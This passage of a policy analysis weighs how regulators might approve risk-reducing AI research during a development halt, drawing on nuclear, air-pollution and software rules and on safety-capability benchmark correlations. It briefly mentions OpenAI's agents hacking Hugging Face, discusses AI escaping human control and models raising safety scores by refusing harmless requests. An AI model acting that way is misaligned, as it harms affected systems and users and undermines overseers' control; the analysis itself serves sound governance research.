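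The result is most sensitive to the estimated risk reduction, which is also the term assessors know least about. The project still just passes if assessors use the pessimistic value for only the direct risk or only one of the two spillover figures, but it fails if they use it for either of the reduction figures. With the other central figures unchanged, the research needs a better than 25% chance of success to pass.

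### What would have happened otherwise?

Whether an activity is net risk-reducing depends on what would have happened without it. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the probability of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Building it first lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival would otherwise have built it first, but raises the risk by 40 points if both would otherwise have waited.

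During a halt, the comparison depends on whether everyone complies with the halt. The interpretability project's spillover is smaller than it looks if a secret project would soon have discovered the same technique anyway, but larger if the secret project is short of ideas and learns the technique from the laboratory. A safety method is also worth more when someone is about to build a dangerous system, but only if they would use it. So the claim that others are violating the halt is not by itself a reason to approve the project.

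AI companies already face a version of this problem in their safety policies, where "marginal risk" means the risk that a model adds relative to a baseline. Companies use different baselines. According to METR, OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological weapons compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's equivalent assumes a world without generative AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that most current evaluations do not systematically measure risk against a baseline.

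Some companies use their competitors as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit references to this approach in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This standard is looser than net risk reduction because it tolerates a small increase in risk.

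Meta's policy goes further, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this rule could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because either could enable the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues compare the general problem to a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to make him fatally ill. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that the man would have died anyway. Similarly, if several exempt laboratories leaked the same capability technique, each could claim that its leak made no difference.

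*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers take into account how they expect competitors to behave, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A baseline that shifts with each new model makes this worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models a slippery slope, because overall risk could grow exponentially while each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last.

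On the day the halt begins, a regulator could set the baseline for judging a project's effect on risk by assuming that the project does not go ahead and everyone else obeys the rules. It could then repeat the calculation assuming that some others break them. If a project counts as risk-reducing only because others are cheating, approving it would give every other laboratory the same argument. Carlsmith would allow safety standards to change if unapproved projects were catching up. That is reasonable, but the decision concerns the whole halt, so individual applicants should not be able to make it for themselves.

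The choice of comparison could also let ordinary frontier training count as risk-reducing. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make this argument. As a safeguard, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

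The argument is much weaker when a halt binds everyone, but it would return as soon as anyone suspected that someone was evading the halt. To address this, assessors could apply Sandberg's preference for direct effects by counting only the risk that the work itself removes and ignoring any benefit from keeping the applicant ahead of its competitors.

### When the risk falls, and for whom

The interpretability project initially adds more risk than it removes. Suppose that all the added risk comes in the first year, and that the expected reduction of 0.040 points is spread evenly over the remaining seven years of the halt. After one year, the project has added 0.025 points and removed about 0.006. It takes a little over four years to break even. An assessor would therefore approve the project if they counted its effects over all seven years, but not if they counted only the first year.

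The result is less certain when effects after the halt are counted. Gan argues that safety knowledge keeps its value, because a method learned now protects every later model. But knowledge about capabilities also lasts, and developers can use it openly once the halt ends. Counting these later effects therefore favours projects with lasting safety benefits and little capability spillover over projects whose capability findings would be most useful in the next round of training.

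There is also a 60% chance, on the central estimate, that the research produces no reduction, in which case the project adds 0.025 points of expected risk to a total that has already reached the cap. So a project that lowers risk on average may still be more likely than not to raise it. A regulator could limit the added risk by approving three months at a time and stopping the work if it missed an agreed target. The laboratory would then incur only part of the direct risk before anyone found out that the method did not work.

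Assessors also have to agree on which catastrophes count. Better alignment makes AI systems less likely to pursue goals of their own. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques could make catastrophic misuse more likely by giving malicious people finer control over a system's behaviour. Whether a given technique has this effect is an empirical question. The interpretability project would increase overall risk if it added more than 0.015 points of misuse risk. It could then pass under Gan's definition of catastrophe, which covers only loss of control, but fail under Barnett and Scher's, which includes misuse.

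*Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of this danger, and that researchers look for safety methods that prevent a takeover without giving users such fine control. Applicants for an exemption could provide the same assessment.

Governments may also disagree about whose safety matters. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classed technologies as neutral if they help attack and defence equally, unless the countries developing them are ones "we identify as responsible". American and Chinese officials would not name the same countries. A joint halt would therefore have to count risk to everyone. If the treaty gave both governments a veto, an exemption that mainly strengthened one of them would probably fail, even if its supporters believed it made the world safer.

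### Who has to prove it?

Both sets of figures for the interpretability project are plausible, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Officials will refuse the project if the laboratory has to show that it lowers risk even on pessimistic assumptions, but they will probably have to approve it if they have to show that it raises risk. One pessimistic estimate is enough for refusal. The net change in risk is +0.020 if only the figures for the added risk are pessimistic, and +0.015 if only those for the reduction are.

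*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers one reason to put the burden of proof on the laboratory. Unlike most AI researchers, who try to show what a system can do, safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. The paper therefore treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive serious attempts to refute it. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative than the rest. Under this standard, a laboratory seeking an exemption would have to state in advance what evidence would show that its project was adding more risk than it removed, and then let critics look for that evidence.

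Wrongly approving the project would also do more harm than wrongly refusing it. If the pessimistic figures are right, approving it adds 0.050 points of risk. If the central figures are right, refusing it gives up a reduction of 0.015 points. If these are the only two possibilities, officials should approve the project only when they are more than 77% confident in the central figures. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith that alignment research is the main purpose of a halt would set a lower threshold.

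Instead of arguing about confidence, officials could require the reduction to exceed the added risk by a fixed margin, as some environmental laws do for pollution. On the central figures, the project removes 0.040 points and adds 0.025, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. It therefore passes if the required margin is 1.5 to 1 and fails if it is 2 to 1. With the other central figures unchanged, each margin corresponds to a minimum chance that the research succeeds:

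| Required margin | Minimum chance of success | Result at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25% | Passes |
| 1.5 to 1 | 37.5% | Passes |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | Fails |

A margin of 2 to 1 would thus exclude any version of this project with less than an even chance of success, even though much good research has odds like that. On the pessimistic figures, the added risk is six times the reduction, so the project would be excluded under any of the three margins. A margin helps protect against moderate optimism, but officials still have to decide which set of figures to believe.

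The number of bodies that can grant an exemption also matters. Sandberg discusses the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone. Some will overestimate its value, and the most optimistic one decides. Suppose five national regulators each have a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent. If one approval is enough, the project goes ahead 67% of the time. If three are needed, it goes ahead about 6% of the time. Sandberg adds that the freedom to act alone is an advantage for beneficial projects, since only one funder has to recognise their value. Requiring a majority would therefore block some good projects too.

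### Many projects at once

Officials would have to approve many projects, some of which would be capability work labelled as safety work. Suppose a sound project lowers total risk by 0.015 points, as in the central estimate, and a mislabelled one raises it by 0.06 points. The table shows the combined effect of 20 approved projects.

| Mislabelled projects | Effect of sound projects | Effect of mislabelled projects | Total |
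|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.27 | +0.12 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.21 | +0.36 | +0.15 |

The scheme adds risk overall if more than one in five approved projects is mislabelled as risk-reducing, because each mislabelled project cancels the benefit of four correctly labelled ones.

Adding up the projects' separate effects probably overstates their net benefit. Two laboratories working on the same interpretability problem may find the same thing, in which case the second adds little safety. If overlap reduced the average benefit of a sound project from 0.015 to 0.010 points, the break-even point would fall from one in five to one in seven. The risks can also reinforce each other. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and the same could be true of two leaked techniques.

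If a stricter margin worked as intended and the remaining sound projects each removed 0.030 points, the scheme could tolerate up to one mislabelled project in three. But an applicant willing to disguise capability work can also exaggerate its benefits, so the margin would mostly exclude honest applicants and the mislabelled share would rise.

Applicants could also divide up their work. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that a developer can make an unacceptable increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% risk in a month, the total is 10%. A halt with a fast track for projects below some level of added risk would encourage applicants to split projects. Officials would have to add up the risk from each laboratory's projects and the total across laboratories.

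Under an effects test, a series of small steps could raise risk even if each project was approved because it was estimated to lower it. Officials would rely on estimates, and laboratories would tend to submit the projects they were most optimistic about. Most errors would therefore overstate the reduction in risk, and they would not average out as the number of projects grew.

### Can anyone estimate such small probabilities?

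A change of −0.015 percentage points is three chances in 20,000. But published estimates of the total risk range from 25% to 75%, though they cover different periods. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the interpretability calculation is falsely precise. Williams and colleagues explain that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, they depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence about them.

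*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a more careful procedure. Assessors first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimate how much the models add. This is feasible for cyberattacks, which happened long before language models existed. The procedure does not apply in the same way to loss of control, because there is no earlier period in which that risk existed and could be measured. Much of the interpretability project's benefit would come from preventing loss of control.

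The decision does not depend on the third decimal place, which the sceptic is right to doubt. If every figure in the central estimate were ten times too low, the project would still remove 1.6 times as much risk as it added, because an error that affects all the terms equally changes the size of the result but not its sign. Officials need to know whether the reduction is larger than the added risk, and Williams and colleagues note that comparisons like this can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Errors matter when they affect one side more than the other, as overconfidence about whether the research will work would.

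Officials could therefore work with ranges. Taking the two estimates as bounds, the interpretability project adds between 0.025 and 0.060 points of risk and removes between 0.010 and 0.040. Because the ranges overlap, the decision still depends on who bears the burden of proof. Officials would need much less precision if they approved only projects whose smallest plausible benefit exceeded their largest plausible harm, but they would then refuse most research with an uncertain payoff.

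Officials could also rank projects without giving them absolute numbers. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a new AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can establish the true outcomes of either. Officials could similarly compare versions of one project. For example, interpretability research on an older, weaker model would probably carry less direct risk and less spillover than the same work on a newer, stronger one, and officials could ask whether it would teach researchers nearly as much. The ranking has to include the option of doing nothing, because even the best project might still increase risk overall.

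Finally, officials could make the estimates once for each category of work and list the categories that pass. They could then spend months on each estimate and consult more people, and inspectors would only have to check whether a project matched an entry. Sandberg's criteria suggest that the safest entries would be work that acts directly on a danger, in small steps, using a well-understood technique. The entries would also have to be specific. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, treats risk as something that can change with the data, the computing power and the conditions of use, even if the model stays the same. An entry for interpretability research would therefore have to name the model, the amount of computing power and the facility, and lapse if any of them changed.

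## How do other fields restrict activity to risk-lowering changes once a limit is reached?

Nuclear regulation, air pollution law and software operations all have rules for what people may change once a system exceeds a limit on harm. Nuclear regulation is closest to the AI case because it tries to prevent rare, severe accidents. The other two deal with smaller, more frequent harms, but their rules for what may continue are simpler.

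### Nuclear power plants

In the United States, the licence for a nuclear plant covers its design, equipment, operation and testing. To change something important, the operator has to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how the operator can support its application with an estimate of the change in risk.

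The estimate comes from a model of the events that could start an accident at the plant, such as a burst pipe or a fire, and the equipment failures and human errors that could follow. If a certain pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the emergency pumps fail once in every 1,000 attempts to start them, that path is expected to lead to an accident once in a million years. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

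| Effect on core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|
| Clear decrease | Acceptable on this measure, whatever the plant's total |
| Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 (Region III) | Considers it without requiring an estimate of the plant's total |
| Increase from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 (Region II) | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
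| Increase above 1 in 100,000 (Region I) | Does not normally consider it |

The operator must also estimate the frequency of large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The limits on this frequency are ten times lower. The NRC calls all the limits approximate and examines an application more closely as its estimates approach them.

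If a plant's total seems considerably above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the operator to focus on lowering it, and the operator may have to explain why it should not do so. Even then, the guide does not forbid a very small increase, so it is looser than a rule that permits only risk-reducing changes.

The NRC came closer to such a rule in a draft guide on fire protection, and a notice from the NRC (2021) announced the final version. The draft covers plants where the agency has already accepted some extra fire risk, for example by letting staff operate equipment by hand instead of protecting its cables. If that accepted risk exceeds the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC will not normally approve any further net increase. For example, if leaving another cable unprotected would add 3 in a million per year to the risk, the operator must either protect the cable or reduce risk in the same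 part of the plant by at least that much. This is the nearest existing equivalent to an exhausted risk allowance, and it requires only that reductions equal the increases they offset.

To be approved, a change must have an acceptable risk estimate and also leave the plant with enough safety margin and enough independent layers of protection, because the risk model omits unforeseen failures. Under NRC guidance, operators may offset a risk increase with an improvement elsewhere, but they should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

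The operator does the calculation and must show that its method suits the decision. Other experts review the model, and NRC staff then reach their own judgement. The NRC's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2018) describes one case. In August 2017 the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to test the containment structures of three reactors for leaks every 15 years instead of every 10. Each reactor had passed its last two tests. The Authority had removed an incorrect factor from its risk model after peer reviewers found it. After a question from NRC staff, it also corrected the way it counted maintenance tests, which had made some equipment look more reliable than it was.

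The NRC approved the change after 13 months, but the Authority could not test less often until it finished the plant improvements that its fire model assumed were complete.

The NRC has also refused applications, including a request from the electricity company Duke for two more years to comply with a fire standard. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* quotes the NRC's answer. The added risk was about four times the most the NRC would accept at a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the most it would accept at a high-risk plant. With the limits in the table, both figures imply an increase of about 4 in 100,000 per year. The same document says that in 1997 Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for failing to get operators to fix known safety problems promptly, so an outside regulator did not guarantee quick repairs.

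A plant that has adopted the fire standard may make a fire protection change without the NRC's approval if the change adds less than 1 in 10 million per year to core damage frequency (NRC, 2019). That is a tenth of the upper limit for Region III, and the agency set it low so that many such changes together would still be acceptable. For a larger change, the plant must submit an application that also adds up the effects of all its fire protection changes since it adopted the standard. A halt could use the same method to stop laboratories from dividing a risky project into small ones.

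In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use their own numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. The NRC's slides on the proposal, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), give December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule.

### Air pollution offsets

The Clean Air Act limits pollution across a whole area, much as a risk allowance would limit the total risk from all developers. If an area misses a national air quality standard, a company that wants to build a major source of pollution there, or expand one beyond a certain amount, must obtain offsets. A contractor's memo for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) defines these as emission reductions beyond those that laws and regulations already require. Under EPA's *Emission Offset Interpretative Ruling* (2019), the applicant calculates its emissions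 and finds the offsets, and the permitting agency checks them before construction.

For ozone, the law sorts areas into five classes, from marginal to extreme. Areas with worse pollution get more time to meet the standard but face stricter controls in the meantime (*Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA*, D.C. Circuit, 2009). One of these controls is a higher offset ratio. Washington State's administrative code (*WAC 173-400-840*) gives the state's ratios for volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone.

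| Area's ozone problem | Reduction required for 100 tonnes of new emissions | Share of offsets that can be false before emissions rise |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 110 tonnes | 9% |
| Moderate | 115 tonnes | 13% |
| Serious | 120 tonnes | 17% |
| Severe | 130 tonnes | 23% |
| Extreme | 150 tonnes | 33% |

The last column follows from the ratio *r* and isn't part of the regulation. The gain disappears when the false share reaches 1 − 1/*r*, so a higher ratio gives some protection against offsets that exist only on paper, as well as reducing pollution when the offsets are real.

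Washington's rule counts only reductions in actual emissions as offsets. Otherwise, a factory that has permission to emit 200 tonnes but emits only 120 could sell the unused 80 tonnes, and the buyer would add pollution without the seller cutting any.

The definition in the EPA's memo compares an offset with what the law requires, not with what would otherwise have happened. It could therefore include the closure of a factory that was about to close for commercial reasons, since the closure lowers actual emissions and no law requires it. But the factory would have closed without selling the offset, so pollution ends up higher than if the new source had not been built.

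Regulators could create a similar scheme for AI by letting a company offset a risky project by switching off some of its models. Existing models in the fictional ledger add 0.25 points of risk a year. If one company's models account for a fifth of that, switching them off for nine months would remove 0.0375 points. That is 1.5 times the 0.025 points added by the interpretability project, so it would meet the 1.5 to 1 ratio for extreme areas. But companies regularly retire old models, so officials would have to judge whether the company had already planned to switch them off.

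### Error budgets in software

Google sets a reliability target for a service and treats the failures the target allows as a budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a game that should handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. When failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops all changes and releases until the service meets its target again. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the most urgent class of problems, which everyone drops other work to address.

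Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* has a narrower exception for bugs. It permits urgent security fixes, but it excludes other bug fixes, even useful ones, unless they address a cause of the increased errors.

Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. A freeze prevents new outages of this kind, much as a halt on AI development stops step hazard, but other failures continue. The policy also requires the team to work on reliability if its own code used up the budget, but allows it to continue developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network problem.

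That flexibility makes sense inside a company that wants to use its engineers' time well, but it would work badly for a shared risk allowance. A developer that had used little of the allowance could ask to continue capability work on the grounds that its competitors had caused the halt, even though the work would add just as much risk whoever was to blame.

A freeze that stops releases but not development also creates problems when it ends. Google Cloud (2018) warns from experience that unreleased changes build up and make a series of broken releases almost inevitable. In an AI halt, researchers might keep improving algorithms without training large models, then put several years of untested ideas into the first new training run. An exemption for this research could therefore add a lot of risk when the halt ended, even if it added almost none during the halt.

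The team that runs the service can calculate the budget itself, because it only has to count failed requests. If people disagree about the calculation or its consequences, the chief technology officer decides. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, the people involved must first agree on the target, and the organisation must commit to using the budget in its decisions. Developers could more easily reach a similar agreement on exemptions before an AI risk allowance ran out, when they did not yet know whose projects a halt would interrupt.

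Google's freezes also end more easily than an AI halt should. Old failures drop out of the four-week count, so a service can return to its target partly because time has passed. If assessors calculated an AI allowance over a rolling period too, development could resume even if no one had made it safer.

### How far the comparison holds

All these rules depend on things people can count, such as tonnes of pollution or failed requests. Core damage is too rare to count, but engineers can estimate its likelihood from the failure rates of parts. The model for Browns Ferry, for instance, includes a chance of about 1.4 in 100,000 that a common cause keeps valves from closing when operators need them to. Nobody has comparable figures for the steps by which an AI system might escape human control.

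AI produces smaller failures, such as the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Developers can learn from these what to fix, but no validated model converts the number of incidents into a probability of catastrophe. The NRC acknowledges that even nuclear risk models cannot explicitly assess how an organisation's performance affects risk. That would be a large omission in a model of an AI laboratory, where much depends on whether staff follow security rules and report problems.

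A mistaken approval would also be harder to undo in AI. The NRC can order more frequent leak tests, and a software team can withdraw a faulty release. If an exempt project reveals a better way to train AI, officials can end the project but can't make other developers forget the method.

A margin above one to one would still help, though the ratios from air pollution law are probably too low. A ratio of 1.5 to 1 protects against offsets that are overstated by up to 50 percent. In the interpretability example, the central estimate of the risk reduction was four times the pessimistic one. If only that estimate was wrong, a project would need a ratio of 4 to 1 to break even. The pessimistic estimate of the added risk was also 2.4 times the central one, so allowing for both errors would require a ratio of 9.6 to 1. That is six times the interpretability project's ratio of 1.6 to 1, and few research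 projects could honestly promise that much.

Officials could instead borrow the NRC's way of deciding which pessimistic estimates matter. An operator has to show that its result would hold under reasonable alternative assumptions, meaning those that experts broadly accept and that have at least as sound a basis as its own. It does not have to answer every imaginable objection. The interpretability project would fail this test if the pessimistic figures were as well supported as the central ones. But AI researchers broadly accept few assumptions about catastrophic risk, so applicants and critics would argue about which alternatives were reasonable.

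The NRC also suggests designing a change so that the largest uncertainties do not affect the decision. A laboratory could do this by studying an old model on isolated computers with no access to the training code for newer ones. Assessors would still be unsure how dangerous a frontier model was, but the decision to approve the project would depend less on that.

A narrow list of permitted fixes transfers well to some kinds of defensive work. The NRC generally lets an operator use an understanding of how the plant works to argue that a change lowers risk, without a detailed calculation. Similarly, officials could approve the repair of a known software vulnerability without estimating the total probability of catastrophe, as long as producing the repair did not create a larger danger. Most alignment research is too new to fit such a list. Google's requirement that a fix address the cause of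 the errors may not suit AI, because many small additions to risk can exhaust an allowance without any single fault to repair.

Outside checking would also be useful, even without an agreed model of AI risk. At Browns Ferry, outside reviewers looked for mistakes in the operator's model of the plant rather than building their own, and found some that made equipment look more reliable. Assessors could check a laboratory's exemption request in the same way. Nuclear reviewers have a published standard to compare a model with, but AI assessors would have to write one.

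The condition in the Browns Ferry approval suggests another rule, that officials should give no credit for a safety improvement until it is in place. They could apply this rule to a company that offered to strengthen its security in return for permission to run a project. They could not apply it strictly to research, which brings its benefit only after the work is done, so they would have to approve research based on a forecast of its benefit.

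## Can alignment research be separated from capability research?

An exemption for alignment research makes sense only if people can do the research without making AI much more capable. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that "alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable". She was arguing against a pause, which she thought would also hold back alignment research. Someone who favours a halt could accept her premise but conclude that exempting alignment research would exempt capability work too.

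Her main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the system to score well with the second model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 because nobody could write most human goals as a formula. OpenAI later applied it to language models, which until then had often continued a user's text instead of answering it. In the company's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed the same year. A purpose test would have approved this research at every stage, and it led to a product that drew enormous investment into AI.

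Critics of the method argue that it teaches a model to play a pleasant character and may leave its underlying goals unchanged. If the goals are unchanged, the example is an even stronger argument against an exemption, because the research had a large spillover and solved less of the alignment problem than it appeared to.

Belrose also points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and so worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expects a pause to bring on another period like it.

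The comparison is weaker for a halt in 2026, because researchers would still have the capable models that already exist, and in 2019 nobody had built any. Belrose feared that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. Today's models are far stronger, and a halt that begins when a risk allowance runs out would come later than the pause she opposed, so researchers would have more to study.

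She also predicts that if officials have to assess every safety project for spillover, they will slow safety research as much as drug regulators slow medicine. This prediction is harder to answer, but officials could avoid some of the delay if they knew which kinds of alignment research rarely make AI more capable.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to measure how strongly safety and capability are correlated. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

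They first put all twelve benchmarks on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and *w* is the list of weights, the models' capability scores are *Bw*. This one combination captured about 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

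Finally, they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings were identical, so the safest models were also the most capable. Zero means the rankings were unrelated, and −100% means one was the reverse of the other.

| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for experiments on overseeing AI (QuALITY) | 89% |
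| Recognising everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people are likely to prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards (three attacks) | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46% to −53% |
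| Not echoing the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. Results on these benchmarks also rose with the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its scores just by training a bigger model.

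In the ethics tests, knowing what is right correlated with capability, but behaving well did not. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming such distinctions without measuring them, because two tests of what sounds like the same property, such as calibration (knowing how confident to be), can give very different results. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that counts only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%.

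The high correlations are more reliable than the low ones. With 26 models, a standard approximation puts the true correlation for ETHICS between 64% and 92%. For a bias benchmark that Ren and colleagues measured at 28.5%, the range is −12% to 61%, which includes no relationship and a fairly strong one. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models come from the same families.

### What a correlation says about a research project

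These correlations describe how safety scores differ between weak and strong models. A research project changes a single model, or what people know about models, and its spillover into capabilities may be quite different from what the correlations suggest. Teaching one model to stop repeating misconceptions would raise its TruthfulQA score even if it improved at nothing else. A new training method could make models both more resistant to jailbreaks and better at mathematics, although the two do not go together across existing models.

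The correlations still help officials decide what evidence to accept. If a laboratory says its new model is safer because it scores higher on ETHICS, officials should ask whether the model is simply more capable. To judge the laboratory's method, they would have to test the same model before and after applying it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a check of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, rejecting any method that clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. They checked only for losses because they wanted to avoid fixes that damaged the model. For a capability-neutrality test, officials would have to reject clear gains as well. They would also have to set the number of test questions themselves, because a short test can have a margin of error wide enough to hide a real gain. Even a long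 test would miss anything that researchers learned from the project and later used on another model.

In more recent measurements, too, safety does not simply follow capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 10% between a model's safety and its general quality as rated by users. But different safety tests also give inconsistent results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks for agents across 18 models, too low to infer that the benchmarks measure one underlying property. Among the 56 benchmarks examined in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), those for the same capability ranked models consistently, while those for refusing harmful requests or avoiding bias often did not. This does not necessarily mean that the safety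 benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reached a similar result with 134 models and eight benchmarks. One common factor explained 47% of the variation in scores, and three factors together explained 77%. Within one group of benchmarks, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A project could therefore pass a capability-neutrality test and raise a safety score just by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

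A better score on a safety benchmark is also weak evidence of a lower probability of catastrophe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks, while just two were designed to find unforeseen ones. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which does not measure how severe the failures are. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Under an effects test, officials could use these scores as evidence that a method has some effect, but they would still have to estimate how much risk it removes.

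### What different kinds of alignment research need

Nobody has measured spillover for each kind of alignment research, so the table below is a judgement based on the evidence above and on how each kind of work is done. It leaves out the effects test because its result would depend on the estimates for each project. All six kinds would pass a purpose test.

| Kind of research | What it needs | Likely capability spillover | Other tests it could pass |
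|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The internals of existing models, old or new | Low to moderate, through what people learn | Capability-neutrality; list |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Frontier models, sometimes with brief further training | Low, unless developers train models to do well on the test | Capability-neutrality; list |
| Oversight of stronger models | A weaker and a stronger model, with new training | High | Probably neither |
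| Robustness | Models in public use, with brief further training | Low for resisting jailbreaks, high for general reliability | Both, for work on jailbreaks |
| New training methods | Repeated training, eventually on frontier models | High for general methods, low for narrow corrections | Capability-neutrality, for narrow corrections |
| Theory | People's time and little computing power | Usually low, occasionally very high | Capability-neutrality |

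Interpretability researchers can do much of their work on old models and use frontier models to check that their findings still hold. Ren and colleagues did not cover this field because it had no well-established benchmarks. Studying a model leaves it unchanged, so the work passes a before-and-after test. The findings contribute to capabilities if someone later uses them to design a better model, and officials could limit this by controlling who sees the results.

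Evaluating dangerous capabilities is one of the few kinds of alignment research that need frontier models from the start, because testing old models doesn't reveal what new ones can do. The draft treaty lists model safety tests among its possible carve-outs. The main danger is that developers can also use a test as a target. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to support experiments on overseeing AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Its scores have a 78% correlation with capability, and developers now routinely use it to measure progress.

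Oversight research is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Its spillover is high because a reliable way to tell good work from bad can also be used to train a model to do better work. Ren and colleagues complain that "scalable oversight", the usual name for this field, has increasingly come to mean improving performance in mathematics. A regulator could reduce the spillover by limiting experiments to small models. That would still permit research like Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which both the weak supervisor and the strong model were small.

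Robustness research covers two different kinds of work. Scores on older benchmarks that test whether a model copes with misleading or altered text have correlations with capability of between 46% and 82%, so work to raise those scores resembles ordinary product improvement. Resistance to jailbreaks correlates negatively with capability. A list of permitted activities should therefore name the attack that researchers want to stop, because listing only "robustness" would permit both kinds of work.

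New training methods are the hardest case, as the history of human feedback shows. A regulator could still distinguish a general method from a narrow correction, such as a small set of examples that stops one model from deceiving its users. Narrow corrections are easier to test, and what people learn from them is less useful for building the next model.

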